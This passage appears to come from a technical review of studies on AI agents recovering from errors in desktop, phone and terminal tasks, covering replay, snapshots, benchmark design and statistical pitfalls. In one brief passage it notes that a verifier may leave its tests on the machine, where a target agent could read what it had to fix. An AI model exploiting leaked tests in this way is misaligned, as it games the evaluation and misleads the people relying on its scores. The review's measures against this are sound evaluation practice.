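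The matched runs don't add much certainty. Hu and colleagues don't state how many of the five recoveries at depth 20 belong to the 180 runs that also reach depth 25. Even if all five do, the chance of them all falling at depth 20 would be 1 in 32 if depth made no difference. With only three, it would be 1 in 8. The language model judge could also have missed a recovery, since humans passed 7 of the 216 runs it failed in the checked sample.

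Even if the drop is real, five more steps also give the error more time to spread and leave the agent with more to undo. At a depth of 15, the screenshot of the mistake stays in view for only about five more steps, because the window moves forward as the target agent works. In the subscription task, the most useful screenshot is the list of payments from step 4, ten steps before the root cause, and it has already left the window in a takeover at depth 10.

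Dropping a screenshot doesn't remove every trace of the mistake either. The original MyPCBench harness keeps the text of all past actions and drops only the old images. *Qwen-CUA* (Qwen Team and XLang Lab, 2026) describes a similar harness that also keeps the agent's written reasoning. An agent that takes over the subscription task at depth 25 might therefore still read that it had left the bank, though it could no longer see the payments.

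Studies of ordinary runs give mixed evidence on how much old screenshots matter. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 55 desktop tasks. When the models had the full text history, increasing the number of screenshots from five to ten changed average scores by less than two points. Replacing that text with brief summaries lowered every model's score, by 6.7 to 24.5 points. But the tasks were short and began from a clean start, so they may seldom have required an agent to remember an old screen.

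In *CausalCache*, Luo, Liao and colleagues (2026) found a clearer benefit on 117 phone tasks. They kept the number of past screenshots fixed but replaced some of the latest ones with older ones that a trained selector rated more useful. Success rose from 30.2% to 36.8%, mostly on tasks they had marked in advance as needing memory across applications. These tasks resemble the workflows in OS-RecoveryEval, so losing screenshots could plausibly reduce recovery there.

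Hu and colleagues also report that agents return to the source application far less often once the screenshot is no longer in their context window. This could be better evidence than the recovery counts, since even weak agents return fairly often, but the paper doesn't give the return rates at each depth. A direct test would restore the same depth-25 states with a window of 30 screenshots, or remove the crucial screenshot from states at depth 10. Without such a test, the memory explanation is plausible, but the zero recoveries support it only weakly.

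### ReRail: training on errors that spread

Hu and colleagues also developed ReRail, a method for producing training examples of long recoveries. It joins short tasks from OSWorld so that one depends on another. For example, one task might be to add up a spreadsheet column, and another to email an amount given in the instruction. In the combined task, the agent has to email the total it calculated, so an error in the spreadsheet carries over into the email.

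For each combined task, the system runs a correct solution and records every intermediate value. It then introduces errors into some of these values and keeps the task only if the task's checks detect at least half of the errors. This left 477 tasks.

The six agents attempted these tasks, and the system compared each failed run with the correct record to find the root-cause step. It repaired earlier slips and replayed the run to the same six depths as in the test. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B then tried to recover from each state, with up to eight attempts at each of three increasingly detailed levels of hints. If every attempt failed, the stronger GPT-5.6 Terra tried once. The system kept the first continuation that passed the checks and removed the hints from it, so that the model would learn to recover without them. It collected 8,577 recoveries, 78.4% of them from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

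After fine-tuning on these examples, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B recovered unaided from 59 of its 571 original failure states (10.33%), up from 2 (0.35%). Its clean-start score on MyPCBench also rose from 9.2% to 24.5%. The trained model recovered from 14.9% of Kimi-K3's failures, compared with 12.0% for Kimi-K3 itself, a difference of only five states.

Some of these recoveries involve little repair. In one task, the user wanted his usual meal from a restaurant. At step 3, Kimi-K3 searched for the restaurant instead of opening his past orders, and it later guessed what he usually ate. The trained model took over immediately after step 3, when there was nothing to undo. It opened the past orders and found that half of them contained the same salad.

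Much of the trained model's apparent recovery skill at depth 0 may be an improved ability to do the tasks. Its clean-start score of 24.5% is about 45 of the 184 tasks. The untrained model failed 167 of these tasks every time, leaving only 17 others, so the trained model must pass between 28 and 45 of the 167 from a clean start, or 17% to 27%. At depth 0, it recovered in 27 of the 167, or 16%. The inherited error therefore lowers its success rate by about 1 to 11 points.

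The control experiment suggests that the recovery examples did teach something more specific. Hu and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same amount of text from successful runs. Its clean-start score rose to 13.8%, or about 25 tasks, which means it had learned to complete at least 8 of the 167. Yet its recovery rate after a mistake stayed at 0.35%, or 2 of 571 states.

Another variant shows why the recovery rate can mislead. When the researchers trained the model on combined tasks without the correct records and deliberate-error checks, its recovery rate was 12.96%, higher than with the full method. But it noticed errors less often, and its clean-start score was only 17.2%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the model indiscriminately redoing earlier work. Redoing work helps in OS-RecoveryEval because every case contains an error. The test has no error-free takeovers, like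 those in AndroidFlux, that would reveal when the model redoes work unnecessarily.

With the full method, the trained model recovered from 11 of 194 states at depth 15, none of 151 at depth 20 and none of 108 at depth 25, across the failures of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Kimi-K3 and EvoCUA-32B. If its success rate had only halved between depths 15 and 20, the chance of no recoveries at depth 20 would be about 1%, so the evidence for this drop is stronger than for the drop between depths 20 and 25 in the original models.

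The timing of the drop to zero fits the memory explanation reasonably well, particularly if the trained model's harness removes old screenshots in blocks of ten, as *Qwen-CUA*'s does. The agent would then sometimes see only the last 11 screenshots, and the mistake could drop out of view well before depth 20. But recovery had already fallen from 19% at depth 0 to 6% at depth 15, and a continued build-up of damage could also have brought it to zero.

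## Rewinding failed runs to find where they could still be saved

No agent recovered unaided from any of the 180 states that Hu and colleagues built at depth 25. Either the agents were too weak or the states were beyond repair, and the recovery rate would be zero in both cases. Two studies from October 2026 help to distinguish these explanations by cutting runs off at many points and testing whether success was still possible. Bang and colleagues let an agent try again from earlier points in its own failed runs. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replay part of a failed run and then apply a repair they know is correct.

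### Four places to restart

Bang and colleagues began with failed OSWorld runs of EvoCUA-32B. A language model, Qwen3.6-Plus, read each run and marked the step where the agent went off track. The researchers then restarted the agent from four points:

- the beginning of the task
- the step just before the marked error
- a random step before the error
- an earlier step that Qwen3.6-Plus chose as the best place to resume

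For the last three, they reset the machine and replayed the recorded actions up to the chosen step. They used the 83 runs for which this replay worked and let the agent try five times from each point. The agent didn't have to repair anything, because the rewind had removed whatever came after the chosen step.

The measure is Success@K, the share of failed runs for which at least one of K attempts completes the task. If p_j is the chance that one attempt from state j succeeds, and there are M states, its expected value is

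Success@K = (1/M) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_j)^K]

All three rewinds beat the full restart, by the widest margin when K was small. The paper plots these results as curves but doesn't give the values in its text. Even rewinding to a random step helped, so much of the benefit may come from keeping work that the agent had already finished.

The step just before the error may not always have been a clean starting point. Qwen3.6-Plus was instructed to mark the step where the error becomes visible, but also to go back and flag an earlier action if later screens show that it was wrong. If the model marked the step where the error became visible instead of the earlier mistake that caused it, going back one step would leave that mistake in place.

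### Why the advantage shrinks with more attempts

Bang and colleagues explain the narrowing gap by the chances to succeed that repeated restarts also accumulate, but those added chances alone don't make the gap shrink. If an agent succeeds in 10% of attempts from the beginning and 20% after a rewind, five attempts raise its chances to 41% and 67%, so the gap grows from 10 points to 26. If the single-attempt rates are 50% and 70%, the five-attempt rates are 97% and nearly 100%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 3.

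For a single task, the gap shrinks from the first attempt to the second only if the two success rates add up to more than 100%. The narrowing therefore suggests that rewinding helped mainly on tasks where the agent was likely to succeed soon, at least after the rewind. This is plausible given how the researchers chose the runs. EvoCUA-32B passes about 55% of OSWorld tasks in their tests, and its choices vary from run to run, so some of the failures were probably bad luck on tasks it can do.

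On tasks that the agent can't complete from any starting point, both curves stay at zero. Success@K then shows no benefit from rewinding, even if a stronger agent could have succeeded from the same state.

### ReTRACE: leaving a successful run and coming back

Resetting a machine isn't always possible. An agent working on a live website or someone's own computer has to undo its own mistakes. Bang and colleagues built ReTRACE, their main benchmark, to test whether agents can do this. It uses OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows.

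Each case starts from a run in which the agent succeeded. The system replays the run to a chosen step, which becomes the target state. It then instructs the same model to act as a "perturbation agent" and do something unrelated to the task. The perturbation agent takes one such action in the short version, or two for GPT-5.4, which tends to begin by taking a screenshot, and up to five in the long version. The agent must then return to the target state.

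These errors are planted, because the model is instructed to go off course. The researchers keep a case only if the resulting state fails the benchmark's check. An unfinished task would usually fail that check anyway, so a failure doesn't show that the detour did any damage. It also doesn't show that recovery is still possible.

### How ReTRACE decides that a state is restored

Comparing screenshots can miss hidden damage, so Bang and colleagues also test how the restored machine behaves. They call a recovery transition-consistent if later actions have the same results from the restored state as from the target state. The idea comes from predictive state representations, which describe a state by what would happen after different future actions.

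The system takes the remaining actions from the original successful run and replays them on the restored machine. If the task's checker passes the result, the hidden part of the state counts as restored. The last screenshot before this replay must also score at least 0.99 against the target screenshot on a standard image similarity index.

Suppose the web service whose configuration file the agent overwrote at step 6 also had a successful run, in which the agent added the new port to the intact file and restarted the service. To test a recovery, the researchers would replay those two actions. If the file was still missing its database address, the service would fail, even if the screen looked right. But if only an unused setting was missing, the service would work and the test would not detect the loss. The test can also reject a good repair, for example if a window has moved slightly and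 a recorded click misses its button.

This method needs recorded actions that reliably lead to success. Bang and colleagues replay each successful run three times and keep it only if all three replays succeed. On average, 64.4% of the candidate starting points pass this filter, but for UI-TARS-1.5-7B on OSWorld only 227 of 1,277 do. The benchmark therefore favours tasks in which small changes in timing or layout don't matter.

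The researchers also asked people to judge cases where ReTRACE disagreed with a simpler test. People sided with ReTRACE in 82% of its disagreements with replay alone, 63% of those with screenshots alone, and only 54% of those with GPT-5.4 as a judge. With 50 cases in each comparison, 54% is too close to an even split to show that ReTRACE is more accurate than asking a model. The guidelines also told people to prioritise visual similarity, which favours the screenshot check in the comparison with replay alone.

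### Recovery with and without an instruction to return

Bang and colleagues use the term "implicit recovery" for cases where the agent continues with its original task after the detour. The table shows how often the agent had restored the target state by the time it ran out of steps. The figures are averages over three sets of OSWorld cases. Newer models have since replaced the Claude and GPT versions tested.

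| Agent | Up to 2 steps | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% | 12.3% | 7.8% |

Bang and colleagues conclude that agents rarely try to restore earlier states and that extra steps don't help, but the fall in the first three rows probably comes from how ReTRACE scores recovery. An agent that closes a stray window is back at the target state after one step. It then carries on with the task, as instructed, and by step 10 its screen no longer matches the target. ReTRACE counts this as a failed recovery even if the agent is about to finish the task. The implicit scores therefore measure how often an agent happens to stop at one particular past state, and they can't be used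 as the recovery rate.

In explicit recovery, the agent receives a screenshot of the target state and instructions to return to it. This raises the success rate by an average of 17.86 percentage points across both benchmarks, with the largest gains for three general-purpose models, Claude, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-9B. Bang and colleagues infer that agents have an ability to recover that they don't use during ordinary work. However, the prompt also reveals that something is wrong, shows the agent exactly where to go, and replaces the original task with the easier goal of getting back. The gain therefore shows that the models can often undo a detour once it has been identified for them, but not whether they could find and repair a mistake of their own.

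Bang and colleagues also suggest that training mainly on successful runs weakens recovery, because the two models specialised for computer use gained less. But those two models had very different results. With a written summary of the target state, UI-TARS-1.5-7B returned in 27% to 32% of short cases, depending on its settings, and EvoCUA-32B in at most 4%. Each model also has its own test set, built from its own successes. EvoCUA-32B's set is 38% slide presentations and has no browser tasks, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B's is 13% slide presentations and a quarter browser tasks. Some of the difference between models may come from the tasks.

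### Does returning help the agent finish?

Bang and colleagues then tested explicit recovery in full OSWorld runs. Whenever a detector reported an error, the agent had ten steps to restore an earlier state before resuming the task. The best of four versions raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 39.4% to 44.3%. The other three raised it by 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points.

With the version that uses a written summary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while EvoCUA-32B fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and neither change clearly exceeds the variation between runs.

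Still, a fall for EvoCUA-32B would fit the opening experiment. That model did better when the researchers rewound the machine for it, so some of its failed runs could still be saved from an earlier point, but it was very poor at getting back to such a point itself. After each recovery attempt, the system also deletes the later history and tells the agent that the environment has been restored. If the attempt failed, the agent continues with a false belief about the state of the machine. In one case, a terminal window covered the font menu, but the agent kept scrolling as though the menu were still open.

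### Applying the known repair

Rewinding a failed run shows that an earlier state was savable if the agent sometimes succeeds from it, but when the agent fails every time, the state might still have been savable. Naagarajan and Streif avoid relying on the agent by using the benchmark's own correct solution.

The researchers developed the test on τ-bench, where an agent uses software tools to serve simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The agent passes if the database ends in the right state. For a failed run, the researchers replay the steps up to a chosen point, apply the changes from the correct solution, and check whether the database reaches the required state. They repeat this for every possible stopping point. The decisive step is the one after which the known solution no longer produces the required state.

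Of 596 failures by Llama-3.1-8B, a small 2024 model, only 66 (11.1%) contained a decisive step, after which the correct actions would no longer have worked. The share was 36.4% for the airline and 2.3% for the shop. In the other 530 failures, the correct actions would still have worked at the end, and the agent had typically stopped early or handed the customer to a human. Across 38 failures with a decisive step from an earlier set of runs, that step came on average 42% of the way through.

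A decisive step in this sense is harder to recover from than a root-cause step. Hu and colleagues look for a mistake that the agent never undid, while Naagarajan and Streif look for one after which the known solution no longer works. For example, overwriting the web service's configuration file is a root cause, but the agent could still copy the lost lines from its earlier printout.

The researchers repeated the test on the newer τ²-bench, using runs by OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-4.1, and on SWE-bench Verified, using a coding agent called CoderForge-32B. As a positive control, they first replayed whole runs whose outcomes were already known, and their method had to give the same pass or fail verdict as the benchmark.

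| Benchmark | Verdicts matched in the control | Failures tested | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, shop | 116 of 120 | 60 | 63.3% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 100 of 100 | 199 | 87.4% |
| τ²-bench, airline | 80 of 100 | – | Not reported |
| SWE-bench Verified | 198 of 203 | 198 | 7.6% |

The method failed the control on the τ²-bench airline tasks. A method that gets one complete run in five wrong isn't reliable on partial runs either, so Naagarajan and Streif give no result for that domain. The 36.4% for airline tasks comes from the older τ-bench.

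### Two readings of the coding repair

Naagarajan and Streif define the reported share as the proportion of failures in which the goal becomes unreachable at some point in the run. They report 87.4% for the telecom failures and 7.6% for the coding failures, but the coding figure can't be right under this definition.

The coding runs were checked in two ways. The strict check requires the correct patch to make the project's tests pass when added to the agent's version of the code. The looser check requires only that the patch can still be applied, and 52.4% of the failures are unrecoverable by that standard. A patch that can't be applied can't make the tests pass, so the share that is unrecoverable under the strict check must be at least 52.4% and can't be only 7.6%.

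The numbers make more sense if 7.6% is the share of runs that could still be saved. The strict reading would then leave 92.4% unrecoverable, 40 points more than the looser one. The difference would be runs in which the patch still fits but the agent's other edits make the tests fail. Even this interpretation doesn't account for every failure, because Naagarajan and Streif locate the decisive step in only 120 of the 198, and 15 savable ones would leave 63 unexplained. The range from 7.6% to 87.4% may therefore compare opposite quantities. It also isn't the full range, since 30 τ-bench airline failures by another agent, Mistral-24B, scored 0%.

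Under either reading, "unrecoverable" is too strong for some of these states. The test adds the correct patch on top of the agent's changes without undoing them first, though a competent programmer would often discard the bad edits and start from the original files. The test can therefore prove that a state is recoverable but not that it is unrecoverable, since another repair might work where the known patch fails.

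### Proving that a state is lost

A computer can check every possible continuation in a small enough environment. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this for a game in which players move bolts between holes. A legal move can make a level unsolvable with no warning. Agents reached a proven dead end in 173 of 439 attempts. When the game then rejected their moves, they mostly assumed their clicks had missed.

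A human player reached a dead end in 52 of 69 attempts at the same game but still completed every set of levels, because players can restart a level. Whether a state is lost therefore depends on which actions the agent is allowed to take. Agents restarted when the researchers told them the board was lost, but most then played into another dead end.

Exhaustive search isn't possible on an ordinary desktop. In *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed*, a study of how to train models on mathematics problems, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use repeated attempts instead. They have a stronger model continue several times from an error and several times from just before it, with the same remaining budget. They label a state recoverable if at least half of the continuations from the error succeed. They label it irreversible but avoidable if at most a quarter of those succeed but at least half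 of the continuations from before the error do.

Of 200 error states, 65 were recoverable, 34 were irreversible but avoidable, and 101 were ambiguous. The stronger model never succeeded when it continued from any of the 34 irreversible states but always did when it restarted from an earlier point, so the problems themselves weren't too hard for it. The labels depend on that model and its budget, and a better model might recover from some of the 34.

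### Lost states in a recovery test

A state from which no agent could succeed measures nothing about recovery, because every agent scores zero on it. If u is the share of lost states in a test set and r is an agent's success rate on the others, the measured recovery rate is

R = (1 − u) × r

An agent that recovers from 40% of savable states scores 40% if the set contains no lost states and 10% if three-quarters are lost. Agents may still rank in the same order, but the measured effect of the error, C = S − R, then combines the agent's weakness with damage that nothing could repair. If lost states become more common at greater depths, measured recovery also falls with depth, even when the agent's ability stays the same.

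OS-RecoveryEval could have this problem. Its definition of a root cause guarantees that the task was solvable before the mistake, but not that it was still solvable afterwards. With the location hint, agents recovered from 226 of the 2,250 states, so those could be saved. Even if every recovery under the other two prompts came from a different state, the total would be only 473. Agents therefore failed all three attempts from at least 1,777 states (79%), and the results can't show how many of those were beyond recovery.

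Removing every state that no agent has solved would be a poor remedy, because it would also remove the hardest savable ones. When Xu and colleagues retested 12 Recovery-Bench states, the Luna version of GPT-5.6 scored zero in 24 attempts from seven of them, and the Sol version did so from five. At least two states that looked hopeless with one model were therefore savable with another. Many of the zeros also came from attempts that broke the experiment's protocol.

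Test designers can check whether a restored state is still recoverable by applying a known solution to it, after undoing earlier changes where the rules allow it. Terminal-Bench tasks already come with reference solutions, so a set like Recovery-Bench could use them for a first check. States where the solution works are fair tests of recovery. The rest need further checking, and any that prove unrecoverable belong in a separate count of how often a mistake is final.

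## Rebuilding the failure state: accuracy and cost

A reference solution can show that a restored state is still recoverable, but the result applies to the original run only if the restored state matches the original. If it doesn't, the target agent may face an easier or harder problem than the source agent left behind, and its score will partly reflect errors in the rebuilding. The two ways of rebuilding a state, action replay and snapshots, differ in the resources they require and how they fail.

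### Action replay and snapshots

For action replay, researchers keep the machine's starting image and a list of the recorded actions. The list takes very little space, and researchers can stop the replay at any step, including one they choose months later. Replay uses machine time but makes no calls to a language model.

But every replayed action must have the same effect as in the original run. Suppose each action has a 99% chance of this, independently of the others. The state after k actions is right with probability 0.99^k, which is 95% after 5 actions and 55% after 60. Real mismatches aren't independent, but a longer run still gives them more chances to occur.

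Replay time also grows with the number of actions, and it grows much faster if researchers restart the run for every takeover point. Testing every step of a 60-step run this way takes 1 + 2 + … + 60 = 1,830 actions, although a single pass of 60 actions visits all the same states.

Restoring a snapshot avoids repeating the run. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves and restores agents' Linux environments. In one test, saving an environment and restoring it on a new machine together took a median of 0.71 seconds. But someone has to save the state when the run reaches it, and the copies take up space. The paper cites about 185 MB as the memory that an agent's software normally occupies. Saving all of it after each of 60 steps would take about 11 GB for a single run.

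| | Action replay | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers store | The starting image and the list of actions | The disk, plus memory if running programs matter |
| Where a test can start | After any step | Only at a saved step |
| Effect of a longer run | More time and more chances of a mismatch | More storage if they save every step |
| Usual cause of failure | An action has a different effect the second time | The copy omits something, or an outside service has changed |

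Researchers can replay a run once, check the result and save a snapshot for all later tests. Hu and colleagues do something similar, starting all three of their prompts from the same restored snapshot.

### Why the same actions can lead to a different state

In AndroidFlux, a main cause of mismatch was state left over from earlier tasks. The source agents had done their tasks one after another on the same virtual phone. Some Android screens, such as the app launcher and file pickers, list recently used items first, so the order of items depends on the agent's earlier tasks. When Lim and colleagues replayed one task by itself, the order could differ, and a click at the recorded position could open the wrong item. Caches and permission dialogs also varied with task order.

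Timing causes other mismatches. The virtual phone draws its screen and carries out actions separately, so a screenshot can show an unfinished animation or a half-loaded page. A replayed click can arrive before its button appears. Some verifiers depend on how much time has passed.

Automatic updates and notifications can change a machine without any action by the agent. Hu and colleagues turn both off on their desktops and treat replay as exact, with annotators checking each run. They have a takeover state at depth 0 for all 619 of their failures, so either every failure replayed correctly or they removed those that didn't before counting.

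Turning off updates doesn't stop services outside the machine from changing. In the web service example, the agent reinstalls a database driver after step 12. If it downloads the driver from the internet, a replay a month later may install a newer version. Restoring a snapshot keeps the old driver, but a login to an outside service may have expired.

Researchers can keep only the runs that replay reliably, as Bang and colleagues did for ReTRACE, but the test then over-represents tasks in which small changes don't matter.

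### The phone errors that did not replay

Action replay reproduced 65 of the 80 human-verified error states in AndroidFlux. Lim and colleagues rebuilt the other 15 by hand, setting up the virtual phone to match the original error and saving a snapshot. They also edited the few details in the agent's history that no longer matched the rebuilt phone.

They then ran six models four times each on all 80 cases. The two percentages are averages over the four runs.

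| Model | Recovered, 65 replayed cases | Recovered, 15 rebuilt cases | Total recoveries in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 20.8% | 51.7% | 20, 22, 23, 20 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 23.1% | 36.7% | 19, 22, 17, 24 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 25.4% | 48.3% | 23, 22, 26, 24 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 26.5% | 36.7% | 26, 19, 26, 20 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 30.4% | 43.3% | 27, 26, 25, 27 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 37.7% | 55.0% | 32, 33, 34, 32 |

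All six models recovered more often in the rebuilt cases. So did all 16 systems in the main comparison, which averaged 56% on the rebuilt cases and 36% on the replayed ones. If Lim and colleagues had discarded the cases that didn't replay, these systems' average recovery rate would have fallen from 39.6% to 35.8%. GPT-5.6 Luna's would have fallen the most, by about 6 points. The ranking would have stayed the same.

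The agreement among the 16 systems is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all faced the same 15 cases and a few easy ones would raise every score. The errors that didn't replay may have been easier to repair. Rebuilding a phone by hand may also have removed unnoticed damage. The mix of source agents isn't an obvious explanation. Gemini Flash, whose errors were the easiest to repair, supplied a larger share of the rebuilt cases than of the replayed ones, but so did Qwen3-VL-2B, whose errors were the hardest.

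The larger AndroidFlux set of 312 cases contains only errors that replayed. If errors that don't replay are easier to repair, the set's recovery rates are somewhat too low.

### How much repeated runs vary

The four runs used the same software, starting snapshot, app versions and random seeds, but a model's recovery rate still varied by 2.5 to 8.75 percentage points between runs. A five-point gap between two models, each run once, may therefore be due to this variation alone.

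Lim and colleagues write that results for the 65 replayed cases vary by two to five tasks between runs, but by their own counts the variation is one to six. They conclude that resuming from a restored state adds no instability beyond that of ordinary runs. The counts don't fully support this. From a clean start on all 116 tasks, MAI-UI-8B passed 60 in each of four runs and GUI-Owl-1.5-4B passed 74. When the models resumed after an error, their totals varied by four and two respectively, even though the set of tasks was smaller. The extra variation could come from rebuilding the state, or from error states that these models can only just repair.

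Snapshots don't remove the variation either. Across runs, GUI-Owl-7B recovered in between three and eight of the 15 snapshot cases. Every run began from the same saved copy, so the differences must have arisen after it was loaded. Besides screen timing, Lim and colleagues point to the server that runs the model. It processes requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch slightly changes the rounding in the calculations, which can change the model's output even when the model always picks the most likely next word.

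### Saving the machine before the verifier runs

The timing of the snapshot matters too. For ReTerm, Xie and colleagues need to save the machine's state at the end of each failed terminal run, but they don't know which runs failed until the verifier has finished. By then, the verifier may have changed the machine by creating files, starting a service or leaving a copy of its tests behind. A target agent that found those tests could read what it had to fix.

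Xie and colleagues avoid this by saving the machine's state first. This means they have to take a snapshot of every attempt, including the successful ones, which they don't need.

### Saving files, programs and history together

Wu and colleagues measured how often tasks still succeed when the environment is only partly restored after a crash. They took 50 Terminal-Bench tasks that an agent had solved, simulated one crash at a random point in each run, restored part of the environment, and replayed the agent's remaining actions. With only the conversation restored, 6% of the tasks succeeded, and restoring the files as well raised this to 48%. The remaining tasks depended on running processes or in-memory data that restoring the files did not bring back.

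When a live model continued the work instead, the two figures were 28% and 34%. A live agent can notice missing files and recreate them, which helps when nearly everything is gone. But it may also respond to a small discrepancy by changing things that were fine. Part of the score in a recovery test would then reflect how well the agent coped with the researchers' omissions.

What a snapshot must include depends on the task. In a larger crash test on solved tasks, restoring the conversation and files was enough for every software repair task from SWE-bench, because those tasks rarely need a program to keep running. On Terminal-Bench, restoring them was enough for only 28% of one agent's tasks and 42% of another's.

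Crab saves the conversation, files and running programs together. It passes messages between the agent and the language model. When the agent sends its next request to the model, its previous command has finished, so the conversation and the machine are at the same point. Crab checks whether any files or programs have changed since the last save and, while the model prepares its answer, copies only what it needs to. If the copy isn't finished when the answer arrives, Crab holds the answer until it is.

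This approach restored every run correctly. With one crash per task, runs took at most 1.9% longer than runs with no crashes or saving. Depending on the agent, 70% to 87% of turns changed nothing that needed to be saved. Saving everything after every turn was equally accurate but took up to 3.78 times as long when 96 environments shared a server. Most of the extra time went to copying memory. A snapshot of the files took at most about 22 milliseconds, while 64 simultaneous copies of 1 GB of program memory took 47 seconds.

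*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses saved states to let an agent return to an earlier point when it gets stuck. The system saves the conversation and the files in the agent's working directory at each model call. After a rewind, it reads the results of earlier steps from a log rather than running the commands again, so a message the agent has already sent doesn't go out twice.

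Their tests show what happens when the history and the machine don't match. They gave GPT-5.4, a model from early 2026, 82 long engineering tasks:

| What the agent could rewind | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.2% |
| Conversation and files | 87.8% |
| Files only | 65.9% |
| Conversation only | 43.9% |

Rewinding only the conversation was worse than not rewinding at all. In the web service example, an agent whose history ends at step 5 would expect the full forty-line file, but the overwrite at step 6 has already ruined it. A researcher who restores the conversation history from one step and the machine from another creates the same problem for the target agent.

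Zhuang and colleagues also ran a small recovery test. They continued each of 50 failed runs twice from identical copies of the conversation and files. The agent completed 8% of the tasks when it could only go forward and 30% when it could also rewind.

The AgentRewind paper gives no figure for how long saving and restoring takes, and the system doesn't save running programs. An agent that has chosen to rewind can often restart them, and AgentRewind still raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 78.7% to 83.1%.

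### Effects that a snapshot cannot undo

Even a perfect copy of one machine can conflict with what has happened elsewhere. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads three people's calendars and proposes meeting times, then picks a time and sends out the invitations. The calendar data turns out to be outdated. The system can restore the state from before the agent read the calendars and repeat that step, but the invitations are still in people's inboxes and may be for a time that the corrected calendars rule out.

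DART checks for such conflicts before restoring anything. It looks for a saved state of the failed step that it can restore without undoing results that a later, completed step has already used, or actions that it isn't allowed to reverse. If it finds none, it restarts the whole task. Yang and colleagues compared this with checkpoint restore in LangGraph, a common framework for building agents. In the scheduling cases where later work was already complete, DART's restored runs always succeeded, repeating a median of one action, while LangGraph's never did. Restarting the task also worked, but repeated a median of 25.5 actions. These tests used planted failures, and people had specified in advance which states were safe to restore, so the results don't show how often such conflicts occur in natural failures.

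Harvested failures are hard to rebuild when the agent had access to real services. Replaying the calendar run would send the invitations a second time. Loading a snapshot would avoid resending them, but the restored machine would no longer match the inboxes. The simplest remedy is to put every service inside the test environment, as MyPCBench does with its imitation bank and airline, so that the researcher can restore them all together.

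### Rewriting the history and handing over

The history is also part of the failure state, and researchers have to convert it to each target agent's format. One model may give click positions in pixels and another as fractions of the screen. Some models keep their written reasoning, while others keep only short summaries.

Lim and colleagues first convert each step of a phone run into a record in a common format, containing the screenshots before and after the action, the action itself with positions on a scale from 0 to 1, and a short past-tense description. A separate program for each target agent then rewrites the record in that agent's format, keeping only as many recent steps as the agent would normally see. Most of the source agents' descriptions break the neutrality rules, so the system replaces them with standard sentences.

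Some agents also read a text description of the buttons and fields on the screen. Lim and colleagues don't store this description, because it would describe the source agent's phone. The target agent gets a new description from the restored phone.

The conversion also removes the reasons for each action, so the handover could lower the target agent's score even if the machine's state is rebuilt exactly. The checkpoint before the error helps control for this.

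*ContinuityBench* offers evidence on how much interruption and handover reduce agents' success when no state has to be rebuilt. The benchmark interrupts agents at controlled points in customer service, app and terminal tasks, then resumes the unfinished work in the live environment. The agents used GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 Flash, both from late 2025. Average success fell from 41.7% in uninterrupted runs to 28.0% after an interruption.

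The 13.7-point drop is probably larger than the handover causes in a typical recovery test. The resumed agent received no earlier context, a structured summary, or the summary with the full action history. If the average includes the runs with no context, part of the drop comes from withholding information that most recovery tests supply. The interruptions also imitated events such as tool failures and users stepping in, which may cause difficulties of their own.

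The summary alone beat the summary with the full history in 11 of 18 combinations of benchmark, model and interruption. If the two were equally good, the summary alone would win at least 11 about 24% of the time. The result supports the designers' conclusion that more context isn't automatically better, but it doesn't show that the full history is generally harmful. The designers also found that richer context could steer an agent too strongly, which resembles the context pollution that Letta described.

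### What a full test costs

OS-RecoveryEval shows how quickly the replay time can add up. Its 2,250 takeover states and three prompts require 6,750 runs. If researchers rebuilt the state from the beginning for every run, and each replay took an assumed 200 seconds, they would need

6,750 × 200 s = 1,350,000 s = 375 machine-hours

before any agent took its first new action. Two hundred seconds allows for about 60 actions at a little over three seconds each.

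Snapshots can remove most of this replay time. Replaying to each state once and reusing the snapshot for all three prompts takes 125 hours. Researchers could also replay each of the 619 failed runs once and save a snapshot at every depth they need, which would take about 34 hours at the same 200 seconds per replay. But a mismatch early in a shared replay would affect up to 18 test runs (three prompts at each of six depths), so researchers would need to check each state before saving it.

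Replay is only one of the expenses. Hu and colleagues report spending about $20,000 on calls to commercial models and using up to 256 AMD graphics processors. These figures also cover producing their training data, so the cost of the test alone is unknown. Ten graduate AI researchers annotated the runs, reviewing roughly 37,000 steps (619 runs of about 60 steps each).

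## How the choice of failures biases the result

A recovery rate can be misleading even if researchers rebuild every failure state exactly, because the failure pool is a filtered sample. It contains only tasks that a particular source agent failed, and researchers usually discard some of those. So two agents that are equally good at recovering can get different scores, and the same agent can score differently on different pools.

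### Why a stronger agent can look worse

Suppose the tasks in a benchmark fall into several types. Let w_k be the share of all tasks that belong to type k, and f_k the source agent's failure rate on them. If researchers run each task once and keep every failure, type k's expected share of the pool is

q_k = (w_k × f_k) / (w_1 × f_1 + w_2 × f_2 + …)

If the target agent recovers from a share r_k of the failures of type k, its measured recovery rate is

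R = q_1 × r_1 + q_2 × r_2 + …

The target's skill at recovery affects only the r terms. The q terms depend on how often the source agent fails, so in a self-takeover, an agent's ordinary skill at the tasks also affects its recovery score.

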